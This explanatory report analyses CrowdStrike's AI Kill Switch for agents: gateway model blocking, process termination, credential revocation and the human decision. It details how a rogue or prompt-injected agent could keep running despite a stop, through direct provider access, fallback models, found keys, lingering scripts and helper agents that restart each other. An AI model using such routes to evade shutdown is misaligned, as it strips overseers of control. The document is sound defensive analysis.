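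The missing false-alarm rate matters because even a low rate could produce far more false alerts than real ones. Guardian found 18,000 agents at one Fortune 500 company, according to Columbus. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each agent reads 50 web pages or documents a day, or 900,000 in all, and nine of these contain an attack. A detector that catches 99% of attacks will usually catch all nine. If it wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand, it will also raise about 900 false alarms that day, and only about one alert in a hundred will be real. For half of the alerts to be real, it could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless document in 100,000.

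Any detection rate that CrowdStrike did publish would also be an average over some set of attacks, and attackers don't have to pick theirs from that set. Someone who can try many versions of a hidden instruction needs only one that works. A buyer would therefore need several measurements, ideally from a tester that CrowdStrike doesn't pay:

1. The share of attacks that Guardian detects, separately for prompt injection, poisoned skills and malicious plugins. The testers should use attacks that are new to CrowdStrike and should be free to adapt them after each failure.
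2. The share of unprompted failures that it detects. Testers could give agents ordinary tasks with a tempting but forbidden shortcut, such as a public file-sharing site, and count how often Guardian raises an alert when an agent takes it.
3. The number of false alarms per thousand agent sessions during normal work. A trial with the buyer's own developers would be best, since agents in a bank and a games studio do very different things.
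4. The time from the harmful action to the alert. Even if Guardian checks prompts almost instantly, a baseline might take much longer to reveal an unusual pattern.
5. How often an analyst using the Agent Graph finds the true origin of an incident and every affected agent, for each supported agent and operating system.

A buyer could do some of this testing itself. Kurtz said in Barcelona that software from Dreadnode, which CrowdStrike has agreed to buy, runs more than 100 attack strategies against a customer's models, applications and agents. A security team could run similar attacks on its own agents and count how many Guardian detects. But according to Alspach, Kurtz also said that findings from Dreadnode's software will strengthen SafeMind. If CrowdStrike trains its detector on those attacks, the buyer won't learn much from a good score about how well the detector handles new ones.

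## How blocking model access stops an agent

Once someone decides to stop an agent, the AI Kill Switch can cut it off from the AI model that supplies its next steps. This works because an agent needs its model repeatedly, often dozens of times in a single task. Falcon Guardian blocks access at an AI gateway, outside the agent's own program, so the block works even if an attacker has tampered with that program.

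### The path of a normal request

Suppose the invoice-collecting agent from the earlier example reaches its model through a gateway. Each round of its work usually goes like this:

1. The agent's program writes a request. It contains the task, a list of available tools and a record of everything done so far, since the model typically starts afresh with every request. The program sends this to the gateway with a key, a long string of characters that works like a password.
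2. The gateway checks the key and the company's rules, and logs the request. It may also search the text for prompt injection or confidential data.
3. If the rules allow the request, the gateway forwards it to the model provider, often replacing the agent's key with the company's own provider key.
4. The provider runs the model and returns the answer through the gateway. The answer is either a final reply or a tool call.
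5. The agent's program carries out the tool call, adds the result to its record and goes back to step 1.

Most of an agent's work happens outside the gateway. In step 5, the program opens files and runs commands on the laptop, and the gateway receives no information about this until the results arrive in the next request.

Tools that the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can be an exception. SiliconANGLE reported in September that CrowdStrike's gateway would apply policy to MCP connections as well as model requests. Such a gateway could also refuse tool calls, but CrowdStrike describes the Kill Switch only as a way to cut off access to models.

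### What happens after the switch

When an authorised administrator activates the switch, it instructs the connected gateways to block access to language models, which leaves the agent unable to decide what to do next, according to a Ukrainian trade report (Компьютерное Обозрение, *CrowdStrike представила інструмент AI Kill Switch для блокування автономних AI-агентів*, 2026).

At step 2 of the invoice example, the agent's program sends its next request as usual, but the gateway applies the new rule and returns an error instead of forwarding the request to the provider. The program still has its tools and its record of the task, but it has nothing to carry out because no new tool call arrives.

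What the program does then depends on how its developer wrote it. It may quit, show the employee an error or retry every few seconds. CrowdStrike doesn't say which error its gateway returns, which could matter because programs often stop trying when a server denies them access but retry when it is unavailable.

An agent that keeps retrying does no harm while the block lasts, but it may resume where it left off when the administrator lifts the block. If it had read a hidden instruction on a web page, that instruction would still be in its record, and the model would receive it again with the next request. Somebody should therefore close the agent's session before restoring access.

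CrowdStrike promises "quick control" over model access but doesn't say how many seconds it takes. Large companies often run several copies of a gateway, and each copy needs the new rule. A model's answer already on its way to the agent may also get through, and a single answer can contain several tool calls. Even if everything works, the agent will probably do a little more after an administrator sends the command.

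### Choosing what to block

The live control blocks a model or provider rather than a single agent. The Falcon Guardian product page defines an AI kill switch the same way, so the wording is probably deliberate.

Subin reports that Daniel Bernard, CrowdStrike's chief business officer, compared the switch to a circuit breaker. That comparison fits the launch version better than Shipley's "surgical precision", because a household circuit breaker cuts the power to everything on its circuit.

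Компьютерное Обозрение warns that cutting off a model behind a payment system or logistics chain could bring a whole company to a halt. An administrator may therefore hesitate to use the switch on a misbehaving coding agent if the payment system depends on the same provider.

To block one agent without blocking the others, a gateway has to match each request to the agent that sent it. It could do this using a key, an identity or a session.

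The simplest method is to give each agent its own key. Most agents already send a key, so the gateway only has to refuse the key of the agent it needs to stop. The method fails if several agents share a key, which is common because sharing saves work. Nnaa's *What Happens When an AI Agent Goes Rogue* describes a hypothetical customer-service agent that jumps from 200 requests an hour to 5,000 and starts opening unfamiliar customer records. If that agent shares its key, replacing the key also stops every other agent that uses it. A key also proves only that the sender has a copy of it, so a rogue agent that finds another agent's key in a settings file could use that one instead.

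An identity can be harder to borrow. CrowdStrike's identity provider for agents grants access only for the length of a task, according to SiliconANGLE. CrowdStrike's *AI Detection and Response*, a page about the wider product category, describes the identities as cryptographically verifiable, so an agent can't pass as another just by using its name. A gateway that checked them could refuse one agent wherever it connected from. But the company would first have to register the agent, so this wouldn't help with agents it doesn't know about.

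A session is a single run of an agent, starting with the user's first prompt. If a developer has four copies of the same coding agent open, a gateway that recognises sessions could block one and leave the other three running. The gateway would need a reliable way to tell them apart. A label that the agent's program attaches to its requests is easy to forge, whereas the Falcon sensor could, in principle, match each network connection to the process that opened it. Blocking a single session can also be too narrow, because some agents start helper agents to share the work, and the helpers may continue in their own sessions.

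CrowdStrike hasn't said which method the Kill Switch uses or will use. It came closest in its September blog post, where it wrote that the gateway would base policy decisions on context such as "the user, agent, endpoint, identity, asset, and security posture". If the finished gateway has that information, it could probably tell agents apart, but administrators would still need a command that lets them use that information.

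### What carries on without the model

The block doesn't affect the agent's code, its credentials or the model provider. It also doesn't interrupt work the agent has already started, and that work can cause the most trouble.

Suppose an architecture firm uses an agent to move its archive of 40 project folders from an old file server to cloud storage. The agent's plan has one step for each folder. In each step, the agent writes a script that copies the files and deletes the originals. When the script finishes, the agent checks the result and updates the index that staff use to find drawings.

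In step 18, the script moves a folder of 6,000 drawings at ten files a second, which takes ten minutes. Two minutes in, a security analyst notices that the agent has set up the new storage so that anyone on the internet can open the files. An administrator blocks the model at once, and the gateway applies the rule within a second or two.

By then, the agent has moved 17 folders completely and 1,200 drawings from folder 18. The script is an ordinary program that doesn't need a model, so it keeps running. It moves the other 4,800 drawings into the open storage and deletes the originals. When the script ends, eight minutes after the administrator acted, the agent's program sends the result and requests the next step. The gateway blocks the request, and the agent stops.

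The block still kept the last 22 folders safe on the old server. But folder 18's drawings have moved and the index hasn't changed, so an architect who looks for them will find an empty folder. The agent would have updated the index a minute later. Now a person has to work out how far the agent got, update the index and, more urgently, close the storage to the public.

If the agent had asked its model before moving each file, the block would have stopped it almost immediately. But that would have taken 6,000 requests for one folder, which is slow and expensive, so it makes more sense for an agent to write a script. The delay after a block depends mostly on how much work the agent starts between requests. This may be a second's work for a chatbot that looks up addresses, but it could be hours for an agent that manages databases or trains models.

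The script in the example ends by itself, but an agent can also schedule a script that will keep running every night after the agent's program has closed. The agent could also have asked the cloud provider to do the transfer, which would then continue on the provider's servers. To stop any of these, somebody has to end the process on the machine that runs it or remove its access to the files.

Some work can also continue at the model provider. Several providers run tools such as web search and code execution on their own servers while they prepare an answer. If the agent sent a request that uses these tools just before the block, the provider may still finish the work. The gateway can withhold the answer from the agent, but it can't undo anything the provider's tools did.

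### CrowdStrike's gateway and its partners' gateways

A company can use the switch with CrowdStrike's own Falcon AI Gateway or with another firm's gateway that it has connected to Falcon Guardian.

CrowdStrike took the Falcon AI Gateway from pre-beta to general availability in about two months, meeting the fourth-quarter target reported in EconoTimes' *Falcon Guardian Adds Runtime Controls to CrowdStrike’s AI Security Tools* (2026). The gateway is so new that few customers can have much experience with it under heavy traffic, let alone in an emergency.

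The gateway adds no separate charge, but EconoTimes notes that the announcement didn't give a price for Guardian itself. The gateway may not work with every agent, because CrowdStrike described it in September as a control point for "supported AI models and services".

Other firms' gateways mainly appeal to companies that already use one. Under the June partner programme, CrowdStrike connected its detection product, then called Falcon AIDR, to gateways from eight companies: the four large partners plus JetStream Security, LiteLLM, Maxim AI and TrueFoundry. CrowdStrike said customers would not have to change their architecture. A company that sends its traffic through Azure API Management, for example, could add CrowdStrike's checks there without changing its agents' settings. In September, CrowdStrike (2026) added Google Agent Gateway, for AI applications that customers build on Google Cloud.

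CrowdStrike built these integrations mainly to inspect traffic. The June announcement covers threat detection, data protection, access controls and policy enforcement, but not the kill switch, which CrowdStrike launched more than four months later. Vaibhavi Gangwar, Maxim AI's chief executive, said in the announcement that customers could inspect prompts before they reached a model and block or rewrite risky responses. A gateway that can block one response on CrowdStrike's advice would probably need little change to block all requests to a provider. But neither the product page nor EconoTimes' launch report names the outside gateways that work with the switch, so Kong and Databricks customers would need to ask whether theirs does.

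To block an agent, Guardian could send the gateway a rule to store and apply by itself. Alternatively, the gateway could check every request with CrowdStrike's service and refuse those that the service rejects. The second design needs a setting for what the gateway does when it can't reach the service. Letting requests through would keep the company's applications running during an outage, but it would also let a blocked agent back in. If the gateway refused all requests instead, the blocked agent would stay out, but all the other agents would stop too. CrowdStrike doesn't publish how its own gateway or its partners' gateways handle a lost connection.

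Companies with an established gateway may already have a more precise way to stop an agent. Gateways commonly let an administrator revoke a single key, which blocks only one agent if each has its own key. The Kill Switch could still save time for a company with several gateways, since Guardian can instruct all the connected ones. It also lets administrators block access in the same product that holds the evidence of what the agent did. But the launch version may add little for a company with one gateway and a separate key for each agent.

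### When the block has no effect

The block misses agents that call their provider directly or use a model stored on the laptop. Raj Rajamani, JetStream's chief executive, said in the June partner announcement that gateways alone can't secure AI because they "only provide surface-level visibility". JetStream sells a rival kill switch, but his point is fair, and it applies to blocking at least as much as to visibility.

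An agent can also get around a block through the gateway itself. Suppose an administrator blocks Anthropic as a provider because a rogue agent uses Claude. Amazon and Google also offer Claude through their cloud platforms, so the same model might still be available under another provider's name. Or the agent might switch to one of OpenAI's models. This wouldn't require any ingenuity, because many gateways and agent programs can automatically fall back on a second model when the first fails, so that an outage at one provider doesn't interrupt work. The fallback could undo the kill switch within seconds unless the administrator blocks the second model too, or the gateway recognises a deliberate block and doesn't look for a substitute.

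Blocking model access doesn't stop harmful software that can run without a model. In CrowdStrike's staged plugin attack, blocking the model would stop the tool calls that triggered each theft. The malicious server would remain on the machine, though, available the next time someone started the agent. A slightly different plugin could have read the credentials by itself every hour, even with the model blocked.

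An attacker can also take control of the gateway. Kaushik, the Gartner analyst quoted by Slashdot, says how well a kill switch works depends partly on whether the agent or the security infrastructure has been compromised. An attacker with administrator rights on the gateway could remove the block, and might also find the company's provider keys there.

### Making the gateway the only route

An organisation has to close the other routes before an incident, which requires controlling both its keys and its network.

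The main rule for keys is to store the provider's keys only in the gateway. Each agent gets its own gateway key, which the provider won't accept, so an agent that tries to bypass the gateway can't log in. The company also has to cancel its older provider keys, because developers will have copied some of them into scripts and settings files. Some providers let customers restrict a key to certain network addresses, so that a stolen key works only from the gateway.

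Keys don't help when an employee signs in to a coding agent with a personal subscription. For that, the company needs a firewall rule that lets only the gateway connect to model providers. The list of blocked addresses should include cloud platforms that offer other companies' models, as well as public services that forward requests to many providers. New ones appear constantly, so somebody has to keep the list up to date. The rule may also cut staff off from ordinary chatbots, and staff will look for ways around it unless the company gives them an approved chatbot.

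When a laptop is away from the office, the company can send its traffic through the company network with a VPN (virtual private network), or enforce the same rule on the laptop itself. For models stored on the laptop, the company can ban the programs that run them, or allow those programs only on machines where it has another way to stop the agent.

The company should decide in advance which fallback models an agent may use and make sure that a block covers them. It should also limit who can change the gateway's rules, and that group should not include agents with administrator access to the gateway's server. The company can test for routes around the gateway by removing the gateway address from an agent's settings on an ordinary laptop and giving the agent a task. If the agent still gets an answer, it can reach a model without the gateway.

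Closing every other route makes the company dependent on the gateway. If the gateway breaks down, all the agents behind it lose their models at once, including those that answer customers or process orders. Most companies will want a spare gateway, which must receive the same blocks as the main one. Some will also want an emergency bypass straight to the provider. A rogue agent could use a bypass that switches on automatically, so it is safer to have a person open it, and only for the applications that need it.

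## Ending the agent's process and withdrawing its access

Blocking an agent's access to its model doesn't stop the agent's program or any scripts it has started, and the agent keeps any credentials it holds. A company needs other controls to end those processes and revoke the credentials, and public information is unclear about which of these controls CrowdStrike has released.

### What worked on 3 November

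According to the CrowdStrike press release quoted by Slashdot, the switch would terminate an agent "at its root, where it runs", starting on the endpoint, where the Falcon sensor already operates. Several outlets then reported the endpoint controls as finished. The Hungarian article *Ügynök-likvidátort rakott a Falcon Guardianbe a CrowdStrike* (HWSW, 2026) reports that the switch can immediately stop an agent, prevent a restart through company policies and remove its network access. Компьютерное Обозрение and *La société de cybersécurité CrowdStrike a lancé un « kill switch »*, on the French site Developpez, also describe all three functions in the present tense.

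The narrower account in EconoTimes, in which only the model block is live, is probably correct. It fits the summary of CrowdStrike's blog post, and by late November CrowdStrike hadn't added endpoint termination to the product page's description of the switch.

The other two promises, blocking a restart and cutting the network, are harder to classify because CrowdStrike already sold less precise versions of both. Guardian's list of permitted agents can keep a whole type of agent from starting, and a security team can isolate an entire device from the network. But neither control targets a single agent, and EconoTimes lists wider containment on endpoints as a feature still in development.

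### Ending the running process

An operating system runs every program as one or more processes, and it can end a process without the program's cooperation. Endpoint termination would use this ability to stop an agent on the laptop or server where it runs, even if the agent is partway through a task.

The sensor already has the access it needs to end an agent's process. CrowdStrike's Daniel Bernard told Subin that the company can "kill a process at the root", and security products have ended malicious programs this way for years. Finding every process that belongs to the agent is probably harder, and if the sensor ends only the main program, the agent's scripts may keep running. When an agent runs a command, the operating system usually starts a new process and records its parent process. A sensor can follow these records from the agent's main program to its scripts, and from those to anything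 the scripts started.

At the architecture firm from the previous section, the agent's script moved another 4,800 drawings into public storage after the model was blocked. Ending the script's process would have stopped the script almost at once and left nearly all of those drawings on the old server. Ending only the agent's main program might have made no difference, because the script could finish without it.

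A sudden stop can also do damage. The firm's script copies each file before deleting the original, so the worst likely result is one incomplete copy. But a script stopped halfway through reorganising a customer database could leave the database unusable.

Some agents share a process with other software. A coding assistant, for example, may run as an extension inside a developer's code editor, and ending their shared process could close the editor and lose unsaved work. Bernard called the choice "very binary", meaning that a customer either kills the agent or doesn't, but the result depends a good deal on how the agent's maker built it.

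Endpoint termination would fill two of the largest gaps in the launch version by stopping agents that call their provider directly and agents that use a model stored on the laptop. Neither kind has to send anything through a gateway. Endpoint termination would still need a sensor on the machine, so it wouldn't stop agents running on a SaaS provider's servers or a contractor's own laptop. It would also leave the agent's credentials valid and the program installed.

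### Blocking a restart

A stopped program can easily start again. The employee may reopen it, thinking it crashed. Many server programs run under a supervisor, a second program that restarts them within seconds of a failure. An agent can also schedule its own next run. Without a rule against relaunching, an administrator might have to end the same agent over and over.

According to Компьютерное Обозрение, Falcon Guardian's policies will end the agent's process and withdraw its access. The most obvious candidate is Agent Access Controls, the list of permitted agents that CrowdStrike introduced in September. SiliconANGLE wrote at the time that Guardian "shuts down" unapproved agents, while CrowdStrike itself wrote about which agents may run. A rule about which agents may launch is technically different from a command to end a running process, though a product could apply both when an administrator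 changes the list.

For an emergency, the rule would have to be narrower than the September list, which works by type of agent. Ideally it would block one agent on one device without affecting colleagues' copies. It would also have to recognise the program reliably. A rule based on the file's name stops working if someone renames the file, and one based on its exact contents stops working after the next update. Security products often check the maker's digital signature instead, which works in both cases, but an agent that a developer wrote last week may not have one.

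Unlike a model block, a launch rule covers agents whatever model they use. By itself, it doesn't end a process that is already running, and it doesn't stop the employee from opening a similar agent in a browser or a thief from using the agent's credentials on another computer.

### Cutting the network connection

Network isolation stops a device or program from communicating with other machines. Since March, CrowdStrike customers have been able to isolate a whole device in response to suspicious AI activity. According to Briefly's *CrowdStrike Falcon Update Makes the Endpoint the Hub for AI Security*, they can first trace the activity to the process behind it. An isolated device typically keeps only its connection to the security company, so the security team can still investigate and later lift the isolation.

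Isolating the computer from the network would have stopped the architecture firm's script from copying more drawings to the cloud. It would also cut the agent off from any model on a provider's servers, even without a gateway. But the employee would lose email, shared files and everything else that needs a connection. Isolating a server that processes orders may do more harm than the misbehaving agent.

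In its press release, CrowdStrike promised a more selective control that would cut off the agent's "enterprise network access". If "enterprise" covers only the company's internal systems, an agent could still upload a file to a public website. A selective block must also cover the programs that the agent uses. Coding agents often fetch and send data with ordinary command-line tools, and a rule that applied only to the agent's main process would miss them.

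An isolated agent with a local model can still read, change and delete files on the device, and a script can do so without a model. Isolation also can't stop work that the agent has already handed to another computer, such as a transfer that a cloud provider is running.

### Withdrawing credentials and permissions

An agent needs credentials for most of the systems where it can do serious damage, and the company can withdraw them without touching the agent. Withdrawing them works wherever the agent runs, including on servers and laptops that the company doesn't manage. It also stops a script that needs those credentials or a thief who has copied them.

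CrowdStrike plans to withdraw an agent's access rights in real time through Falcon Next-Gen Identity Security, according to Компьютерное Обозрение. Withdrawing access that quickly is difficult because of how logins work. After an application checks a password, it usually issues a token, a temporary pass that the program shows with each later request. Disabling the account prevents new logins, but some applications accept an existing token until it expires, often after about an hour, and an agent can copy a great many records in that time. To stop the agent sooner, the company also has to cancel the token, and the application has to check for cancelled tokens.

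If an agent uses an employee's account, an administrator who disables the account cuts off the agent's access to the company's systems, but also cuts off the employee and any other agents that use the account. In the case of the finance assistant that requested a code repository, this would lock out its employee, possibly on the day payroll is due.

This is the main practical argument for the Agentic Identity Provider, or Agentic IdP, CrowdStrike's service for giving agents their own identities. CrowdStrike says that the service connects each agent to the people and workloads behind it and adapts the agent's access "as risk and context change". A company could therefore withdraw the assistant's access without affecting the employee's, or remove only the riskiest permissions, for instance by letting the assistant read invoices but not approve payments. In the broadcast interview that Villamil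 reports, Shipley presented the service and Falcon Guardian as a way to limit the damage an agent can do. That is fair even without a kill switch, because an agent with fewer permissions can do less damage.

The benefit depends on how many of the agent's credentials the service controls. If a developer has pasted a permanent database key into the agent's settings file, the database would still accept that key after the agent lost its official identity. Before relying on identity controls in an emergency, a company would have to find such keys and replace them with temporary credentials.

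Withdrawing an agent's access leaves its process running. The agent can still work on local files and public websites, and it may look for another way into a system that denies it access. If it finds a second key on the same laptop, it could regain access within minutes, perhaps just to finish its task and without intending to evade the company.

### SaaS access and browser sessions

Agents often access SaaS applications through a standing permission. When an employee clicks "Allow" to connect an assistant to a calendar or customer database, the application accepts the assistant's requests from then on. Changing the employee's password may not cancel this permission. Someone has to remove it in the application's settings, and in a large company that may be a different person for each application. SecurityBrief quotes Ankur Shah, the chief executive of the AI security company Straiker, as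 saying that "'open a ticket' is not an incident response plan". Shah has a commercial interest in this view, but an agent can keep working overnight while a ticket waits for someone to handle it.

CrowdStrike intends to coordinate the withdrawal of access through Falcon Shield, which already connects to several SaaS platforms to read their agents' settings. Shield would also need permission to change those settings, and each platform would have to support the change. For an agent that runs on the SaaS provider's servers, withdrawing access may be the customer's only control, because the customer has no process to end or device to isolate. Anything the agent had set up inside the application could remain afterward, such as a rule that forwards every new invoice to an outside address.

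An agent can also use a web application by operating an employee's browser. If the employee has already logged in, the agent doesn't need a password, because the website has stored a cookie in the browser, a small file that identifies the session. The agent's clicks look much like the employee's to the website. CrowdStrike plans to end such sessions through its Seraphic enterprise browser.

If the browser only closes the page or blocks the agent from it, the session may stay open on the website, and a copy of the cookie could work in another browser. The copy becomes useless if the website itself cancels the session, though the employee would then have to log in again, a minor inconvenience. Компьютерное Обозрение reports that the control would end sessions in web applications but doesn't explain which method CrowdStrike will use. A model block neither restricts the page nor cancels the session,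 but it would stop a browser agent that needs a new instruction from the model for nearly every click.

### When an agent has started other agents

All these controls become harder to use when the agent has helpers, which may run on other machines and have their own credentials. Coding agents already split large tasks among helpers, and Parth Shah, Straiker's head of product, predicts in *The Agentic Kill Switch* (Shah, 2026) that the most important agents will soon run other agents around the clock.

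Suppose a company uses an agent on a laptop to coordinate a product launch. The coordinator starts a second agent on a cloud server to update the website and gives it its own key to that server. It starts a third agent inside the company's customer database to write to buyers. The coordinator then reads a web page containing a hidden instruction and passes the instruction to the other two agents as part of the plan. A security analyst notices something odd on the laptop and ends the coordinator's process.

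The two helpers keep running because they don't depend on the laptop. They also have their own credentials, so disabling the coordinator's identity wouldn't stop them either. A model block might stop all three agents at once if they share a provider and a gateway, but the agent in the customer database probably uses neither. To stop all three, the company has to know they exist. The most convenient list of helpers was in the coordinator's working memory, and ending the coordinator first may have destroyed it.

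Helpers left running can also restart a stopped agent. For example, two agents might check on each other every ten seconds and restart whichever has stopped, a feature their developer may have added for reliability. If an administrator ends one and waits half a minute before ending the other, the first will already be running again and can restart the second. To stop both, the administrator has to end them before either can restart the other, or block restarts first.

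When there is time to plan, a sensible order would be:

1. Save the record of which agents the coordinator started and what credentials they received.
2. Withdraw the permissions that let any of these agents start new agents or issue new credentials, so that the list stops growing.
3. Block relaunches on every machine involved.
4. End all the processes as close together as possible, and switch off the agents on SaaS platforms.
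5. Cancel the remaining credentials, tokens and sessions, then check for scheduled scripts and for agents missing from the list.

The order changes when an agent is causing urgent harm. If the agent in the customer database is sending a fraudulent payment request to a new buyer every few seconds, the administrator should stop it first and reconstruct the list afterwards, even at the risk of losing some evidence.

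CrowdStrike's plan for "coordinated" containment suits this problem better than six separate consoles would. The Agent Graph could supply the list of agents, and the Agentic IdP could show which identities belong together. But both would have to record when one agent started another, even if the second ran on a different company's servers. If the system covers only five of six agents, the console will show five successful stops, which may give an administrator false confidence.

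### The status of each control

The table gives the position in the latest reports that describe each control. Where outlets disagree, it follows EconoTimes' account of what was live.

| What the control removes | Where it acts | Status | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from the AI model | A connected AI gateway | Live | EconoTimes, 3 November 2026 |
| The running process | The device, through the Falcon sensor | Planned "soon", with no date | EconoTimes, 3 November 2026 |
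| The ability to restart | The device, through Guardian's policies | Live for whole types of agent. As part of the switch, probably still in development | CrowdStrike, 1 September 2026; Компьютерное Обозрение, 4 November 2026 |
| The network connection | The device | Live for whole devices. For a single agent, probably still in development | Briefly, on the March 2026 release; EconoTimes, 3 November 2026 |
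| Credentials and permissions | Falcon Next-Gen Identity Security | In development as part of the switch | Компьютерное Обозрение, 4 November 2026 |
| Access to SaaS applications | Falcon Shield | In development | Компьютерное Обозрение, 4 November 2026 |
| Browser sessions | Seraphic enterprise browser | In development | Компьютерное Обозрение, 4 November 2026 |
| Agents in cloud environments | Not specified | In development | EconoTimes, 3 November 2026 |

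The table has no row for the Agentic IdP because it issues and limits identities, and CrowdStrike announced it separately in September. It would make the identity control more precise, but a company could use it without ever activating a kill switch.

### How MuleSoft and Straiker stop agents

Two rival products focus on what an agent can access. MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch blocks credentials, so it doesn't need a sensor on the machine where the agent runs. According to Axios, it can target anything from a single request to a whole company account, which also addresses the precision problem in CrowdStrike's launch version. An operator who suspects a problem in one customer-service conversation could stop that session while the agent continued to serve everyone else. As with all identity controls, the weakness is that the agent's process keeps running and any credential outside MuleSoft's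 control still works.

Straiker introduced its Agentic Kill Switch on 4 August 2026. According to Shah, it can revoke an agent's tools, freeze its memory, suspend its session or take a whole fleet of agents offline. Unlike blocking the model, revoking tools still lets the agent ask what to do next and get an answer, but the agent can't act on it. Freezing the memory should preserve evidence and keep the agent from adding to a record that an attacker may have poisoned. Shah says freezing works "where supported", so it is probably unavailable for some agents. The fleet command would help with an agent that has many helpers, provided that Straiker has found them all, but it would also stop agents that are working properly.

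Shah also argues that an AI gateway differs from a kill switch because a gateway inspects and controls requests, while a kill switch contains an agent that should no longer operate. By that definition, CrowdStrike launched a gateway control under the name of a kill switch. The definition favours Straiker, and a gateway that refuses every request can still stop many agents. Shah doesn't explain what "offline" means for a coding agent on a developer's laptop, where revoking tools might leave a script running, just as blocking the model does. A buyer could test all three products by running a harmless version of the architecture firm's script and counting how many files it moves after the command to stop.

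## The human decision and the claim "you stay in control"

"When you deploy agents with a kill switch, you stay in control," CrowdStrike's George Kurtz said at the launch of the AI Kill Switch, EconoTimes reports. For that to be true, someone has to judge an alert correctly and act before the agent does much damage. The company using the agent also has to repair whatever the agent did in the meantime.

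### The sales argument

According to 杨, Kurtz told CNBC that everyone was building agents and nobody had a button to turn them off. He compared the switch to a car's airbag, a protection worth having even if the company designed its agents to behave. The comparison is more modest than the slogan, because an airbag limits the injuries from a crash but doesn't prevent it. It also makes the switch sound better than it is, because an airbag inflates by itself in a fraction of a second, whereas a person has to decide to use the switch.

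Kurtz's business argument is that the more certain a company is that it can stop its agents, the more of them it can put to work. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing* (Otto, 2026) quotes the X post in which he made this argument. Daniel Bernard likewise told Subin that being able to turn agents off matters for the next chapter of AI adoption. CrowdStrike was making this pitch before it had a kill switch. When Kurtz introduced Falcon Guardian in September, he told the audience that it would help them "accelerate AI adoption" (BizTech, 2026).

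This argument is partly right. A bank would be foolish to give an agent access to its payments with no way to stop it, but it might reasonably do so with a tested stop. But running more agents also means more incidents. Suppose the switch halves the average damage from an incident, and the company feels safe enough to run three times as many agents. If each agent is as likely to go wrong as before, total damage rises by half. The extra agents' work may still be worth more than the added damage. But if the switch can't reach some of the agents the company thinks it can, the average damage will fall by less than half.

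CrowdStrike has a commercial interest here. 杨 reports that Kurtz called keeping agents safe a huge market opportunity, and CrowdStrike can sell companies more protection as they run more agents. EconoTimes reports that Jim Cramer, who hosts CNBC's Investing Club, thought the switch might lift the company's shares.

Kurtz has also argued against slowing AI down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. Kurtz answered that the existing risks would remain, and he repeated the point in Barcelona, according to Alspach. He is right that a slowdown would do nothing about the agents companies already run. But a company could want both a slowdown and a kill switch, and of the two, only the kill switch is good for CrowdStrike's sales.

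### Who decides

CrowdStrike's software can detect what an agent is doing, but a human has to decide to cut the agent off and, later, to give it back its access, Subin reports. According to the press release that Slashdot quotes, only an authorised administrator can trigger the switch, and CrowdStrike records every action in an audit trail. In most companies the work would probably go like this:

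1. Falcon Guardian raises an alert about an agent.
2. An analyst looks at the evidence and, if it is unclear, asks the agent's owner what the agent was supposed to do.
3. An authorised administrator decides whether to stop the agent, and how many other agents to stop with it.
4. The connected gateways apply the block, and the command goes into the audit trail.
5. The company finds the cause and repairs the damage.
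6. An administrator restores access, which should produce another entry in the audit trail.

Guardian can take some actions without a person. In CrowdStrike's September demonstration, the Falcon sensor automatically blocked an attempt to steal credentials. This division of work is sensible because an agent's user loses a few minutes if the software wrongly blocks one action, but the company may lose a good deal of money if it wrongly stops an agent that processes orders.

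Shipley told reporters that CrowdStrike gives the human "all of the context they need". That seems too strong, because the security team may still have to phone another department to learn why an agent did something odd, which takes time. When CrowdStrike launched Guardian, Kurtz said that AI had changed the speed of attacks. A procedure that waits for a person gives the attacker more time to act.

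Each company has to choose its authorised administrators. If it authorises only three senior managers, all of them may be asleep when an agent goes wrong at 3 a.m., but authorising fifty people gives an attacker fifty accounts to try to steal. Shipley said that a customer can shut down all its AI if necessary. An attacker who stole the right account might do the same during a working day to sabotage the company, without having to manipulate any agents.

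One way around this is to let any analyst on duty stop a coding agent, but require two people for a block that affects a whole provider. A company that buys Falcon Complete, CrowdStrike's managed service, should also decide in advance whether CrowdStrike's analysts may stop an agent themselves or must call the customer first. Otherwise, analysts on the round-the-clock service could spend the night trying to reach someone at the company.

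The audit trail helps mostly afterwards. An investigator can see who gave the command and when, and a manager can check whether anyone has misused the switch. But this record doesn't prove that the agent stopped. At the architecture firm, the trail would show the model block, but the investigator would need the sensor's records to see that the script had kept running.

### If nobody decides

OpenAI's 30-minute rule requires staff to pause the activity if they are still debating whether an alert is a false alarm when the time runs out.

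With CrowdStrike's switch, an agent keeps running until somebody acts. An unsure analyst will be tempted to wait for more evidence, especially if the agent belongs to an important department. The analyst can expect a complaint within minutes of a wrongful stop, while the harm from waiting may go unnoticed for weeks.

A CrowdStrike customer could adopt OpenAI's rule without new software, just by instructing its staff to use the switch when the time runs out. The rule may suit OpenAI better than most companies, though, because pausing an internal test mainly delays OpenAI's own work. A bank that pauses its payments agent also affects its customers. Thirty minutes is also a long time for an agent that acts every few seconds.

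### What a delay costs

A simple formula gives the number of things an agent does before it stops:

**actions before the stop = rate × (detection time + decision time + enforcement time)**

Detection time runs from the agent's first unauthorised action to the alert. Decision time runs from the alert to the administrator's command, and enforcement time runs from the command to the agent's last action.

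In a hypothetical case, a wholesaler uses an agent to keep its suppliers' records up to date. The agent reads a forged invoice with a hidden instruction and starts replacing suppliers' bank details with an attacker's. It takes 20 actions a minute. Guardian raises an alert after two minutes. The administrator then spends ten minutes finding out whether anyone in finance ordered the changes, and the block takes another half a minute to take effect. By then, the agent has taken 20 × (2 + 10 + 0.5) = 250 actions.

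Of these, 40 came before the alert, 200 while the administrator was deciding, and 10 after the command. All the figures are invented, but they make it easy to compare improvements:

| What changes | Detection (minutes) | Decision (minutes) | Enforcement (minutes) | Actions before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 250 |
| The switch works instantly | 2 | 10 | 0 | 240 |
| Detection is twice as fast | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 230 |
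| The administrator decides in two minutes | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 90 |
| Staff take the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allows | 2 | 30 | 0.5 | 650 |
| The alert waits eight hours for the morning shift | 2 | 480 | 0.5 | 9,650 |

A faster switch shortens only the enforcement time, so even a perfect one would prevent just 10 of the 250 actions. The wholesaler would gain far more from an administrator who can reach the finance department quickly, or who doesn't have to ask. The best argument for Guardian's Agent Graph is that, if it does put the evidence in one place, it could save more time than any improvement to the switch.

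Enforcement matters much more when an agent has started a long script, like the one at the architecture firm that moved 4,800 files after the command.

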